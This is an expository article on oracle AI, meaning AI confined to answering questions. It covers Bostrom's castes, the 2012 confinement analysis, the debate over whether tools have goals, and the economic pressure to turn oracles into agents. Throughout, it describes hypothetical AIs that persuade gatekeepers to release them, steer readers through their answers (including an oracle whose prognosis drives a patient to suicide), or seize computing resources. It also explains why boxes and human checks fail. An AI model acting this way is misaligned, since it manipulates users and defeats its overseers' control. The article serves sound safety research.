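# What must be solved before a general AI can be confined to answering questions

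## What an oracle AI is and what its design takes for granted

An oracle AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that can affect the world only by answering people's questions. It has no robot arms, money or internet connection. It is proposed as a safety measure, because a machine much more capable than people could do great harm if it acted freely on the wrong aims. An oracle appears to offer most of what people would want from such a machine, such as cures, designs and forecasts, while leaving every action to humans.

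*Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first suggesting the name. The best-known analysis is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Bostrom wrote at Oxford with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. People have since argued over whether an oracle is easier to make safe than an AI that acts freely, or whether making it safe would require solving the same problems first.

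The proposal concerns general AI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at human level or above. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level general AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Most writing on oracles is about a stronger kind of system, superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, which Wilks (2019) quotes, covers any mind that would "greatly outperform the best current human minds" over a wide range of general mental abilities. Wilks points out that the definition requires this range because machines have long beaten people at single narrow skills such as arithmetic and chess. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, comparing a superintelligence with large organisations of humans. On either definition, the oracle can out-think its operators, the people who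 ask the questions, read the answers and can switch the machine off.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs into four "castes", including oracles, genies and sovereigns. Katja Grace summarises the castes in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range.

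An oracle asked how to treat a disease returns text. A genie told to treat it makes a drug, gives it to the patient and stops. A sovereign with a standing brief to improve human health might start work on the disease before anyone had mentioned it. Grace notes that, despite the name, an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would count as a sovereign.

The remaining caste is the tool, which has no aims of its own, like ordinary software, but is far more capable. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry on tool AI that contrasts it with an agent. An agent here is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. A route planner is a tool because it displays the shortest way home without choosing its output to influence whether the driver takes it.

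Oracles are hard to place in this scheme because an oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. People disagree about whether a powerful oracle must be an agent. Grace tries replacing the castes with two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how much say humans keep in what it does. Oracles still end up in two places. *Oracle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, classes them as genies, which makes sense if a question is just another command to carry out.

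The castes can also imitate one another. Operators could order a genie only to answer questions, or they could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions for a genie's task and carry them out themselves. The castes therefore give operators roughly the same power, and Bostrom separated them because each suits a different set of precautions. If operators would confine a genie to a sealed workshop anyway, they may do better to give it no workshop and ask it only for a blueprint.

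Those precautions come in two main kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by isolating it or restricting its output. Motivational control shapes what the system aims at, so that it does not try to do harm. One way to state an aim exactly is with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. A system built around one chooses whatever it expects to lead to the highest number, even if the person who wrote the function never thought of that option. The great attraction of an oracle is that it seems far better suited to capability control than a genie or a sovereign, because a machine that only has to produce text can do so from inside a locked room.

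### The design of 2012 and the channel it leaves open

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to guess how anyone would build a general AI. They made three assumptions about the machine:

- It runs on a spatially limited substrate, such as a computer in a known place.
- Operators can shut it down and start it again without damaging it.
- Its background information sits in a separate read-only store, which operators can attach and detach.

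A limited substrate gives the operators a boundary to guard. Safe shutdown lets them stop the machine when an answer looks wrong, and wipe it between questions so that no plan carries over from one to the next. The detachable store lets them restore a wiped oracle's medical knowledge without restoring its memory of earlier conversations.

These modest assumptions give less protection than they seem to. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, gives reasons to doubt each of them. Software is easy to copy, so a boundary around one computer works only while no copy exists outside it. An economy may come to depend so heavily on the oracle that nobody dares to switch it off, and then it hardly matters that the hardware would survive. As for the store, a very capable system could infer a great deal from the wording of the questions alone, and the operators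 would have no good way to estimate how much they had revealed.

The companion paper nonetheless treats physical isolation as the easy part. Engineers know how to build walls, and developers can add as many barriers as they think necessary. The paper prefers crude barriers because a clever AI might hack an advanced electronic lock, but without a body it could not break down a wall. A general AI with access to a factory would have countless ways to escape or do damage, and a sealed room removes them.

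Confinement must leave one channel open, the oracle's answers, because people have to read them. Closing it too would make the machine perfectly safe but useless. The answers themselves can cause several kinds of harm. The oracle could persuade a gatekeeper to give it more access, supply a brilliant piece of technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, or simply be so helpful that its operators stop checking its answers.

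The companion paper's evidence on the first of these is five role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and tried to talk volunteers into letting him out. He succeeded in three. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a gatekeeper who expects to be persuaded, and whose only job is to refuse, can give in even to a human arguer.

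*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 analysis for the claim that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI's aims conflict with those of its users. The paper adds that a prediction can change the outcome it describes once people act on it. Isolation does not prevent this problem, which can arise even when the AI has no hostile aims.

### Four things that must already be in place

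If isolation is not enough, the safety of an oracle has to come from somewhere else, and the proposal quietly relies on four other things:

1. a system general enough to answer the question;
2. control over that system, so that it does what its designers specified;
3. a specification of what counts as a true and useful answer;
4. a specification that rules out answers which steer the reader.

They form a rough chain, with each depending on the one before. Control is useless without a system capable of answering. Even a good specification is useless if nobody can get the system to follow it. Steering is hard to define without some account of the answer the reader should have received instead. Control also depends on specification in one respect, because motivational control means giving the system an aim, and somebody has to be able to state that aim. Control and specification therefore have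 to be solved together.

Suppose that a doctor asks an oracle how to treat a patient's disease, and take away one item at a time.

Without generality, the doctor has something like a search engine for drug trials. It may do well on common conditions, but it can't help with a new disease, or with a patient whose three other illnesses interact with the standard drug, because a good answer draws on chemistry, physiology, statistics and some grasp of what the doctor wants to know. How much generality a useful answer needs is disputed. Narrow oracles can be quite safe. Arbital's example is a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, people might manage to build one safely, but there is no apparent way to use it to save the world.

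An oracle that is general but not controlled could work out the right treatment, but nothing would make it recommend that treatment. If its training left it with some other aim, then without ever leaving its locked room it might recommend a compound that clears up the disease and also has some other effect that none of the doctor's tests would reveal. The doctor would see the patient recovering and ask another question.

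If designers can control an oracle but have not adequately specified the answer they want, it will do exactly what they specified and, without any malice, give the wrong answer. If they asked only for truth, "give the patient a medicine that works" would qualify, though it is useless. If they asked for the cheapest way to end the disease, the answer could be to let the patient die. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, argued that a system built only to answer correctly will do so and treat any damage as irrelevant.

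The same discussion illustrates the last gap with a patient who asks an oracle how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The oracle replies that there is no hope and that a painful death is close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the forecast comes true at no cost. The oracle scores well on both correctness and price because it chose its words for their effect on the patient.

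Another participant objected that a tool-like design would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it, so this behaviour would appear only if someone deliberately programmed it in. That may well be true of some designs, but the objection depends on the separation surviving in a system that can predict its readers, which is most of what is in dispute. The example is also extreme. In a milder case, an oracle might list two sound treatments and describe one a little more warmly, and no fact-check would catch it.

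Even with all four in place, an oracle could still do harm if its operators misused it. Bostrom raised this problem in 2014, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* raises it again as a question of who gets access to such a powerful resource. The problem concerns people and institutions, and any other type of AI would pose it too.

### The verdict of 2012

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed control methods and found the results discouraging. They concluded that physical confinement was not enough and that the alternatives were insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They took the oracle's problems to be accuracy and containment, and still judged these strictly simpler than making an unconfined general AI safe.

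The companion paper gives an argument for that second judgement. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and utilitarians each tried to build an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ wildly. But the same groups would all agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. The paper then compares the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take a very long description and "stay in the box and be accurate" seems to take a short one, so the safe oracle should be easier to build by many orders of magnitude. The paper presents this as a heuristic that shouldn't be taken too literally.

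The argument is sound but incomplete, because the short description leaves out the ban on steering. A religious group and a utilitarian group could agree on every fact about the patient's disease and still disagree over whether the answer should mention assisted dying and whether leaving it out would be manipulation. A description that settles such cases has to include some of the values that the oracle was supposed to do without.

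The companion paper partly concedes this. It says that designing a safe utility function for an oracle is "not much simpler" than designing one for an AI in general, and that anyone who could do it could most likely build a safe unrestricted AI instead. The LessWrong entry reports a stronger claim from Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles, which was based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. On that view, an oracle with goals can have a deep impact on the world through its answers alone, so it is safe only if its designers have fully specified human values. The two positions differ over how much of human values designers must specify before an oracle can answer a question truthfully without also deciding what the person who asked will do.

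## Whether a general AI must exist before an oracle

People usually picture an oracle as a finished general AI in a locked room. This picture combines two separate claims. The first is that an oracle must itself be general, because nothing narrower could answer the questions people most want to ask. The second is that engineers must build a general agent before they have anything to confine. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and the development of language models suggests that this is roughly the situation.

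### What an informative answer requires

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that informative accuracy is AI-complete, meaning that achieving it requires solving the central problems of AI together. A machine that achieved it could therefore do nearly anything else a general AI could do.

Suppose someone asks an oracle who will win the next election. The oracle could answer with the predicted position of every atom in the country on the morning after the vote, which would be accurate but useless. A useful answer leaves out almost all of that detail and gives the winner's name, perhaps with a margin. People can pick out the name because they know what elections are for, but nothing in the list of atoms marks it as the part worth keeping. The right details also depend on who is asking, since a campaign manager needs results by district, while a currency trader may care only about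 the size of the majority. The oracle therefore has to know which simplifications a given person will accept, and because people ask about everything, that knowledge has to be about as broad as human interests. Writing this requirement as a specification is a further problem.

The argument is convincing about breadth but weaker about AI-completeness. The chatbots of 2022 already answered at a suitable level of detail, such as names and margins, because they had learned from human writing what people leave out. They still got many facts wrong and could not reliably carry out long tasks. Choosing the right level of detail turned out to be largely separable from answering correctly, which was harder.

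Bostrom's 2014 book also connects oracles to general AI. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. If so, people who choose to build an oracle still face the difficulty of creating general intelligence, and their choice only affects how they use it.

### How far a narrow oracle gets

Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is a pocket calculator. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, looked for more powerful narrow oracles and settled on mathematical software. Computer algebra systems work out exact derivatives, integrals and the like. One of the earliest, Schoonschip, did calculations for quantum field theory. Interactive theorem provers check that every step of a proof follows from stated axioms. These proofs take a lot of work to write, but they give much stronger assurance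 than an algebra system does, so Sarma and Hay proposed combining the two kinds of software.

The 2012 argument is weak when applied to such machines because the person asking has already simplified the question. A mathematician who wants an integral evaluated writes it in a notation that specifies what would count as an answer, so the machine doesn't have to guess what she is interested in.

In economics, by contrast, someone might ask what will happen to rents if a city doubles its property tax. The answer depends on landlords, migration, planning law and whether the next council will reverse the tax. A system trained only on past rents and tax rates would fail because no clear boundary separates the facts that matter from the rest. Even if it had all the facts, no notation would specify whether the person asking meant average rents or the rent on her own flat. Questions about politics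 have the same two features, as do most questions people would want an oracle to answer.

A narrow oracle can also be harmful. Sarma and Hay point out that a larger AI using one as a component might exploit the oracle's flaws to mislead the human user. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing limits on AI development, Aguirre (2025) would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

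Aguirre also describes a system between a calculator and a general superintelligence. A developer could use half of a computing budget for broad training and the other half to make the system extremely good at a smaller range of tasks. The system would be superhuman at those tasks and have roughly human general understanding. This would suit an oracle, because reading a question and wording the reply take breadth, but probably not superhuman breadth. It would work well for a biologist who asked how a protein folds, but less well for a doctor whose patient has several interacting illnesses.

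### Answering came before acting

A language model starts as a neural network that developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. This training never requires it to act in the world. The likely continuation of a question is often its answer, so a good enough predictor can answer questions on law, medicine or cookery. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity both appeared in 2022 and gained the ability to act later. Developers released or made major agentic updates to 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025.

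Two additions turned models that answered questions into agents. The first was tool use, in which a program scans the model's output for commands, such as a web search or a line of code, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model as text. The model still only produces text, but a line that would be an answer if shown on a screen becomes an action when the program executes it. Reinforcement learning then changed the model itself. Developers had it attempt tasks and adjusted it to make whatever had led to success more likely, which made it much better at long sequences of steps.

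The resulting systems are general in a looser sense than in the 2012 argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than human level at most intellectual work. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the report's finding that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but were still "jagged", failing at some seemingly simple tasks. People who want hard mathematics done therefore no longer have to choose a narrow machine, although strict provers remain valuable for checking proofs, and Sarma and Hay saw little reason to think that machine learning would absorb computer algebra.

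AI systems are already widely deployed as agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the key developments of the past year. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Their index includes only products that can change things on a computer, choose their own tools, and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

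The index also grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. ChatGPT's single chat window operates at levels 1 to 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise which requests will set off real actions. Perplexity, which began by answering questions, now also offers Comet, a web browser that operates at levels 4 and 5. Once a user sends Comet a request, they cannot easily step in until it has finished.

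The index covers only agents, so it can't show how many products remained question-answering services, but it is good evidence about which kind of system came first. No one had to build a general agent and confine it to get a machine that answers questions on almost any subject. It is less certain that a superintelligent oracle could be built the same way, because some of current systems' ability comes from the training that made them agents.

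### Confining an agent or stopping at a predictor

Developers can build an oracle by confining a finished agent or by training a predictor and stopping there. A finished agent already has everything it needs to plan and act, so one breach releases a working agent. A predictor contains no such agent, but the danger is that somebody will later add tools and more training, so its developers have to guard against people with access to the model as well as against the model itself. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, is pursuing a predictor of this type. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to an isolated environment, for only 9 of the 30 existing agents they examined.

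A theorem from Google DeepMind helps settle which kind of ability depends on the other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a finite environment that it can observe completely and whose rules don't change. The agent receives goals with up to *n* steps and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The paper proves that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

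The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals, such as "reach A or reach B". A competent agent goes for whichever it is more likely to achieve, so its first move reveals which that is. Many such choices, with the goals varied slightly, narrow down the underlying probability. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

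If an event has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent at goals of 11 steps, the estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.24. For goals of 101 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.07. An agent can carry out long plans only if it has, in effect, learned an accurate model of its surroundings.

A general agent therefore already contains a predictor, but the theorem does not imply that a predictor contains an agent. This fits the history of language models and counts against the idea that an oracle must first be built as an agent. The theorem's assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the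 model recovered from the agent gives only the probabilities of outcomes, which somebody would still have to turn into answers that people can use.

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs, which Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016). Both programs begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could keep the calculation and leave out the execution. But if the two parts are that easy to separate, anyone with a copy of the tool can add the execution step.

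### The pressure to act on answers automatically

Gwern argues that people will turn oracles back into agents because agents beat tools in competition. The argument rests partly on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an analyst takes nine hours to prepare a recommendation and a manager takes one hour to read it and act. An oracle that did the analyst's work instantly would cut the total from ten hours to one, and no better oracle could cut it further. In general, if people account for a fraction *h* of the original time, even a perfect oracle makes the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed. As an oracle improves, its owner therefore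 gains more by removing the person who reads its answers.

Having a person read an oracle's answers before anyone acts on them might be worth the delay if it led to better decisions. Gwern's counterexample is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, Gwern says, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks, that the opposing program could exploit. Chess is an unusually favourable case for this argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor who reads an oracle's treatment plan also judges whether the patient would want it, and that judgment is still needed when the oracle is stronger.

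Gwern also thinks that agents will give better answers than tools. A system that can choose its own data, or try something and see what happens, learns things it could never learn from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo reached professional level at the board game Go by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. But much of what Gwern counts as action takes place inside the computer. A system can select its training examples or play millions of simulated games and still affect the world only through its answers. This works where a simulator or an automatic checker can stand in for the world, as in Go or formal mathematics. Nobody has a comparable simulator for an economy, so an oracle that never ran experiments would be at the greatest disadvantage on the questions for which it most needs to be general.

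A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a case in which a controller asks a tool for the best plan that the controller's resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, and probably the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The argument assumes only that the tool compares plans accurately, not that it has a hidden motive.

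According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on AI risk, laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern would predict the growth that Staufer and colleagues recorded, but that growth doesn't show that people are disappearing from the process. Developers have kept some human checks even where they slow the product down. For example, ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, and some coding agents ask before they edit a file.

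Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that one developer's success in confining an AI may be of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and deliberately frees it. Established companies have a reason to avoid freeing an AI, because an autonomous system's failures can be expensive. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 2012. But this caution gives start-ups an opening to compete by taking the risk. Other people might free an AI because they think confinement is wrong, because they trust the AI, or because they are losing a war and have little left to lose.

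Sotala adds that once people stop checking its answers, an AI can end up in control without leaving its box. An official can even avoid blame by following every recommendation. His example is a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where it points, giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality. On this view, whether a system is an oracle depends partly on its operators' habits, which can change even if the system stays the same.

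An oracle could still be useful. A group that had the only powerful one for a year could use its answers to work out how to make later agents safe. But the benefit would depend on how long competitors took to catch up, which the design of the box can't control.

### Keeping some systems limited on purpose

Aguirre wants governments to change the incentives. He considers AI dangerous when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants developers to avoid combining all three. He calls a general and intelligent system without autonomy a passive "oracle", and thinks it could supply much of what people want from AI. He proposes hard caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run systems. He also proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, with exemptions when developers can show that a system is weak, narrow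 or passive. An agent might still be faster than an oracle with a human reader, but its owner would have to pay for the damage it did.

Aguirre's plan answers the economic argument in economic terms, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the spread of agents. Gwern's essay also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. The weak point of Aguirre's plan is enforcement, because liability and caps would have to apply to nearly every capable developer, including those in countries that see an advantage in refusing.

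Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. One of the two approaches he suggests is to train "myopic" systems with a deliberately weak ability to plan. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal any model of the world. Training a system to act short-sightedly therefore does not guarantee that it has learned what an oracle needs to know, and that knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, such as training in prediction.

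Aguirre's other suggestion is an oracle that tends not to answer questions about what to do. It would be harder to turn into an agent, because it would not readily supply a plan for a surrounding program to execute. But it would also tend not to answer a doctor who asked how to treat her patient. She could ask about the likely effects of each drug and choose for herself, but then the oracle could help only with treatments she had already thought of.

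## Whether a system can answer questions without having goals of its own

Aguirre's passive oracle and LawZero's predictor both depend on a system that can answer questions without having goals of its own. Many people who propose an oracle see this as its main attraction, because if the machine has no goals, nobody has to check whether it has the right ones. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle must have goals whether or not anyone notices them.

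### From answering a question to wanting more computers

Yudkowsky thinks people imagine that answering can be separated from the purposes behind it because they overlook what answering involves. A man who says "7:30" when asked the time wants to answer, and he can do so only because he learned as an infant to turn his head and later bought a watch, yet he doesn't feel that he is pursuing a goal.

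His argument, with one later addition, has five steps:

1. Almost every possible answer to a hard question is wrong.
2. A system that reliably gives a right answer must therefore select it from the wrong ones.
3. Selection of this kind is optimisation, which means steering towards a small target in a large space of possibilities. A system that optimises has a goal, in this case a correct answer.
4. That goal creates subgoals, such as finding efficient problem-solving strategies, improving its own code and acquiring information.
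5. Computing power and other resources also serve the goal, so a capable enough oracle has a reason to acquire them.

The fifth step comes from a wiki entry by pedrochaves and colleagues that reconstructs the argument. In their extreme case, an oracle works out that it could answer more accurately by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, and doing so kills everyone. Yudkowsky imagined a different disaster, in which the universe is filled with tiny users asking tiny questions that can be answered quickly and with little computation.

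The first two steps are hard to dispute. If one answer in a million is right, picking it out takes about 20 bits of selection, or 20 yes-or-no choices. But a printed table of logarithms also gives the right number out of many wrong ones, and it has no goals. People did the selecting when they compiled it. Developers likewise do much of the selecting for a language model when they train it, before any user asks a question.

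Yudkowsky expected a quibble about the word "goal". He replied that the optimisation pressure has to be there whatever people call it, and that it has to be very powerful. This seems right, but the fifth step also depends on what the pressure acts on. Let *S*(*a*, *t*) measure how well an answer *a* fits the truth *t*, and compare two rules that an oracle might follow:

- Choose the answer *a* with the highest *S*(*a*, *t*).
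- Choose the plan *p* with the highest expected value of *S*(*a*, *t*), where *p* is a whole course of action that ends in an answer.

An oracle that follows a rule for choosing among answers never considers buying computers, because that isn't an answer. One that follows a rule for choosing among plans will prefer to get more computers first if that raises its expected score. Both pick a right answer out of many wrong ones, so knowing that an oracle does this isn't enough to infer which rule it follows.

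Yudkowsky expects something like the rule about plans because answering hard questions requires planning. The system has to decide what to find out, which method to try and how to improve itself. A chess program plans in a small way when it decides which line of play to examine next, but it doesn't try to get a bigger computer. So planning a computation doesn't have to lead to planning about the world. It is less clear that the two would stay separate in a system that understood computers and knew it was running on one.

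### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky rejected the third step, the move from selecting to having a goal. In 2012, when he co-headed the charity evaluator GiveWell, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's organisation. One objection was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents.

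Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, a route planner like the one in the first section. It scores several routes and displays the best, so it optimises in the sense that Yudkowsky's argument requires. But it has no overall quantity to maximise, so tricking someone into taking a route would serve no goal. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

He also distinguished his tool from the oracles that people at the institute discussed, which were either a hostile AI trapped in a box or an AI with a utility function carefully designed to make it want to help. A tool has no motives to contain or to get right. This mattered to him because he had little faith in getting motives right. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the institute switched on an AI whose values it believed it had proved safe.

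Karnofsky had answers to the subgoals as well:

- **Information.** A tool takes its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, it displays that fact as a recommendation, and people decide whether to collect the data.
- **Self-improvement.** Programmers could put a tool through a process of improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool.

So even if an oracle could benefit from more resources, Karnofsky's design includes no instruction to acquire them. His one explicit condition is that programmers can separate calculation from execution, as in his two short programs from the previous section. He thought they could do this with nearly all modern software.

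Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) is mostly about what the tool AI design leaves unexplained. The design needs four components that nobody had described: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without checking every possible one, and one that explains the chosen plan to the user.

The planning component alone may have to be very powerful. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of moves will do, but it still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such a tool would be powerful, but that doesn't show it would have goals of its own.

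His more damaging point is that making a tool's answers understandable would require an agent. People can easily check a route on a map, but if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After accepting a dozen such answers on faith, they would ask the designers to make the tool's plans understandable. The designers would then have to write a program that models the user, predicts what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. This program would be an agent in the sense used here, because it selects its outputs for their effect on a person.

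The result depends on how the program scores explanations. If it rewards predictions that come true as the user understands them, the patient from the first section can receive a hopeless prognosis that leads him to suicide. If it rewards outcomes that the user would call good, the program may tell him something false because believing it will lead to such an outcome. If it rewards the user's happiness, the scoring will favor explanations that talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

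Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each right about a different kind of program. Google Maps shows that software can search for the best option and display it without trying to influence anyone, at least where a fixed format is enough to explain the result. Yudkowsky's reply applies once designers choose explanations by their effect on readers. Developers of language models have often done something close to this by training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. These models also don't clearly meet Karnofsky's condition. Their developers didn't write a separate calculating step inside the neural network, so they can't simply leave out the acting step.

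### Oracles with goals and calculators without them

In March 2012, while he ran the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser published the taxonomy of oracles mentioned in the first section. He defines an AI as a system with goals, so he calls an oracle with goals a "True Oracular AI" and one without goals an "Oracular non-AI", which is in effect a calculator that turns questions into answers. pedrochaves and colleagues describe three informal types of calculator.

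| Type of system | What it does | What its designers still have to solve |
|---|---|---|
| True Oracular AI | Aims to give people the information they ask for and nothing else | A full specification of human values |
| Advisor | Gathers data and works out what people ought to do | A full specification of human values |
| Question-Answerer | Gathers data and answers a particular question | How to tell it apart from an Advisor, and how to make its answers safe |
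| Predictor | Takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data | Possible goal-seeking behaviour, and the influence of its predictions on people |

The taxonomy is useful because it doesn't treat a lack of goals as settling the matter. A doctor might ask a Question-Answerer which of two drugs gives patients like hers longer to live. If she then asks which one she should prescribe, she is using the same machine as an Advisor, because the answer depends on how to weigh extra months against side effects. The goal comes from her question, and the machine can't answer without an assumption about what she ought to care about.

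The division between the two main branches is less useful. It makes "an AI without goals" a contradiction in terms, which settles by definition the question Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were debating. It also has no category for a system that is only partly goal-directed, or that is goal-directed only when asked certain kinds of questions.

### Whether the oracle saves any work

The top row of the table leads to the circularity objection. Suppose that an oracle with goals is safe only if its goals fully match human values. Building a safe oracle then requires specifying those values and getting a machine to follow them. Anyone who can do that can build a safe AI of any kind, so building an oracle instead saves no work.

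Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a 2008 post. He wrote that if people can ask an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, then building the oracle must be as hard as building that AI. In a comment on the post, he added that he reconsidered Bostrom's idea every year or so and asked how much safety it would add, but he thought its builders would not be "skipping any of the theoretical work".

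He also tried to show that even the modest-sounding parts of the specification are hard. One suggestion he had heard was to forbid the AI from affecting the world except through its answers, by assigning infinite negative utility to any other effect. But a computer can't think without moving electrons, and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it. If some other effect has probability *q*, and the outcome is otherwise worth *u*, the expected utility is

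*q* × (−∞) + (1 − *q*) × *u* = −∞

for every *q* above zero. Every option scores the same, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a silly version of the proposal. A better one would ignore effects that are too small to matter, but then somebody has to define which effects matter. He did not conclude that an oracle was impossible, only that specifying one was a large part of the problem that its advocates hoped to avoid.

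Armstrong's argument starts from the premise that an oracle needs few instructions. As the first section described, people with opposed values would agree that it should stay in its box and answer accurately. Critics pointed out that the same people would agree just as readily on "obey my commands", which is as short and describes a genie. Armstrong agreed that it describes a genie, but not a *safe* one, which he thought would need to share human values in a way that a safe oracle would not. He called this a judgement call.

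*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says that oracles are "not particularly safe" but are "still strictly safer" than general AIs. A machine that can act freely can do everything it could do by talking from inside a box, and more, so confining it removes ways to cause harm and adds none. A similar argument also supports the 2012 Oxford paper's claim that an oracle's problems are strictly simpler.

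But "strictly easier" could mean slightly easier or much easier. If making a free AI safe meant solving a hundred problems, an oracle that required solving 95 of them would be strictly easier, and so would one that required solving five. Armstrong's comparison rules out the claim that an oracle doesn't reduce the work at all, but the reduction could still be very small, which would be nearly as bad for the proposal.

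The circularity objection depends on the words "only if". An Advisor, or an oracle that chooses its answers for their effects on the world, probably does need something close to a full set of human values, because a capable system could do enormous damage through answers alone. It is much harder to see why a system that scores answers only against facts would need those values to determine whether a drug shrinks a tumour. Yudkowsky's example is limited in the same way, because an oracle could be very useful to medicine without being able to write the code of a perfect AI. So the objection holds for oracles that aim at outcomes or give advice, but nobody has shown that it holds for every useful oracle.

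Sometimes the facts don't settle which answer to give. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) points out that if an oracle predicts that share prices will fall, people may sell and make them fall, while the opposite prediction could also come true. Since either prediction could be accurate, accuracy isn't enough to determine which one the oracle should make. Ideally it would make the one that was better for humanity, but deciding which is better raises the question about values that people had hoped an oracle would avoid.

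Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, gives another defence of oracles, which holds even if they are no easier than agents to build safely. Once a company has built a well-behaved agent, a rogue employee could probably make it stop asking permission, delete the code that restrains it and set it loose. Byrnes thinks that stopping at oracles would leave a technical barrier between such an employee and a dangerous agent.

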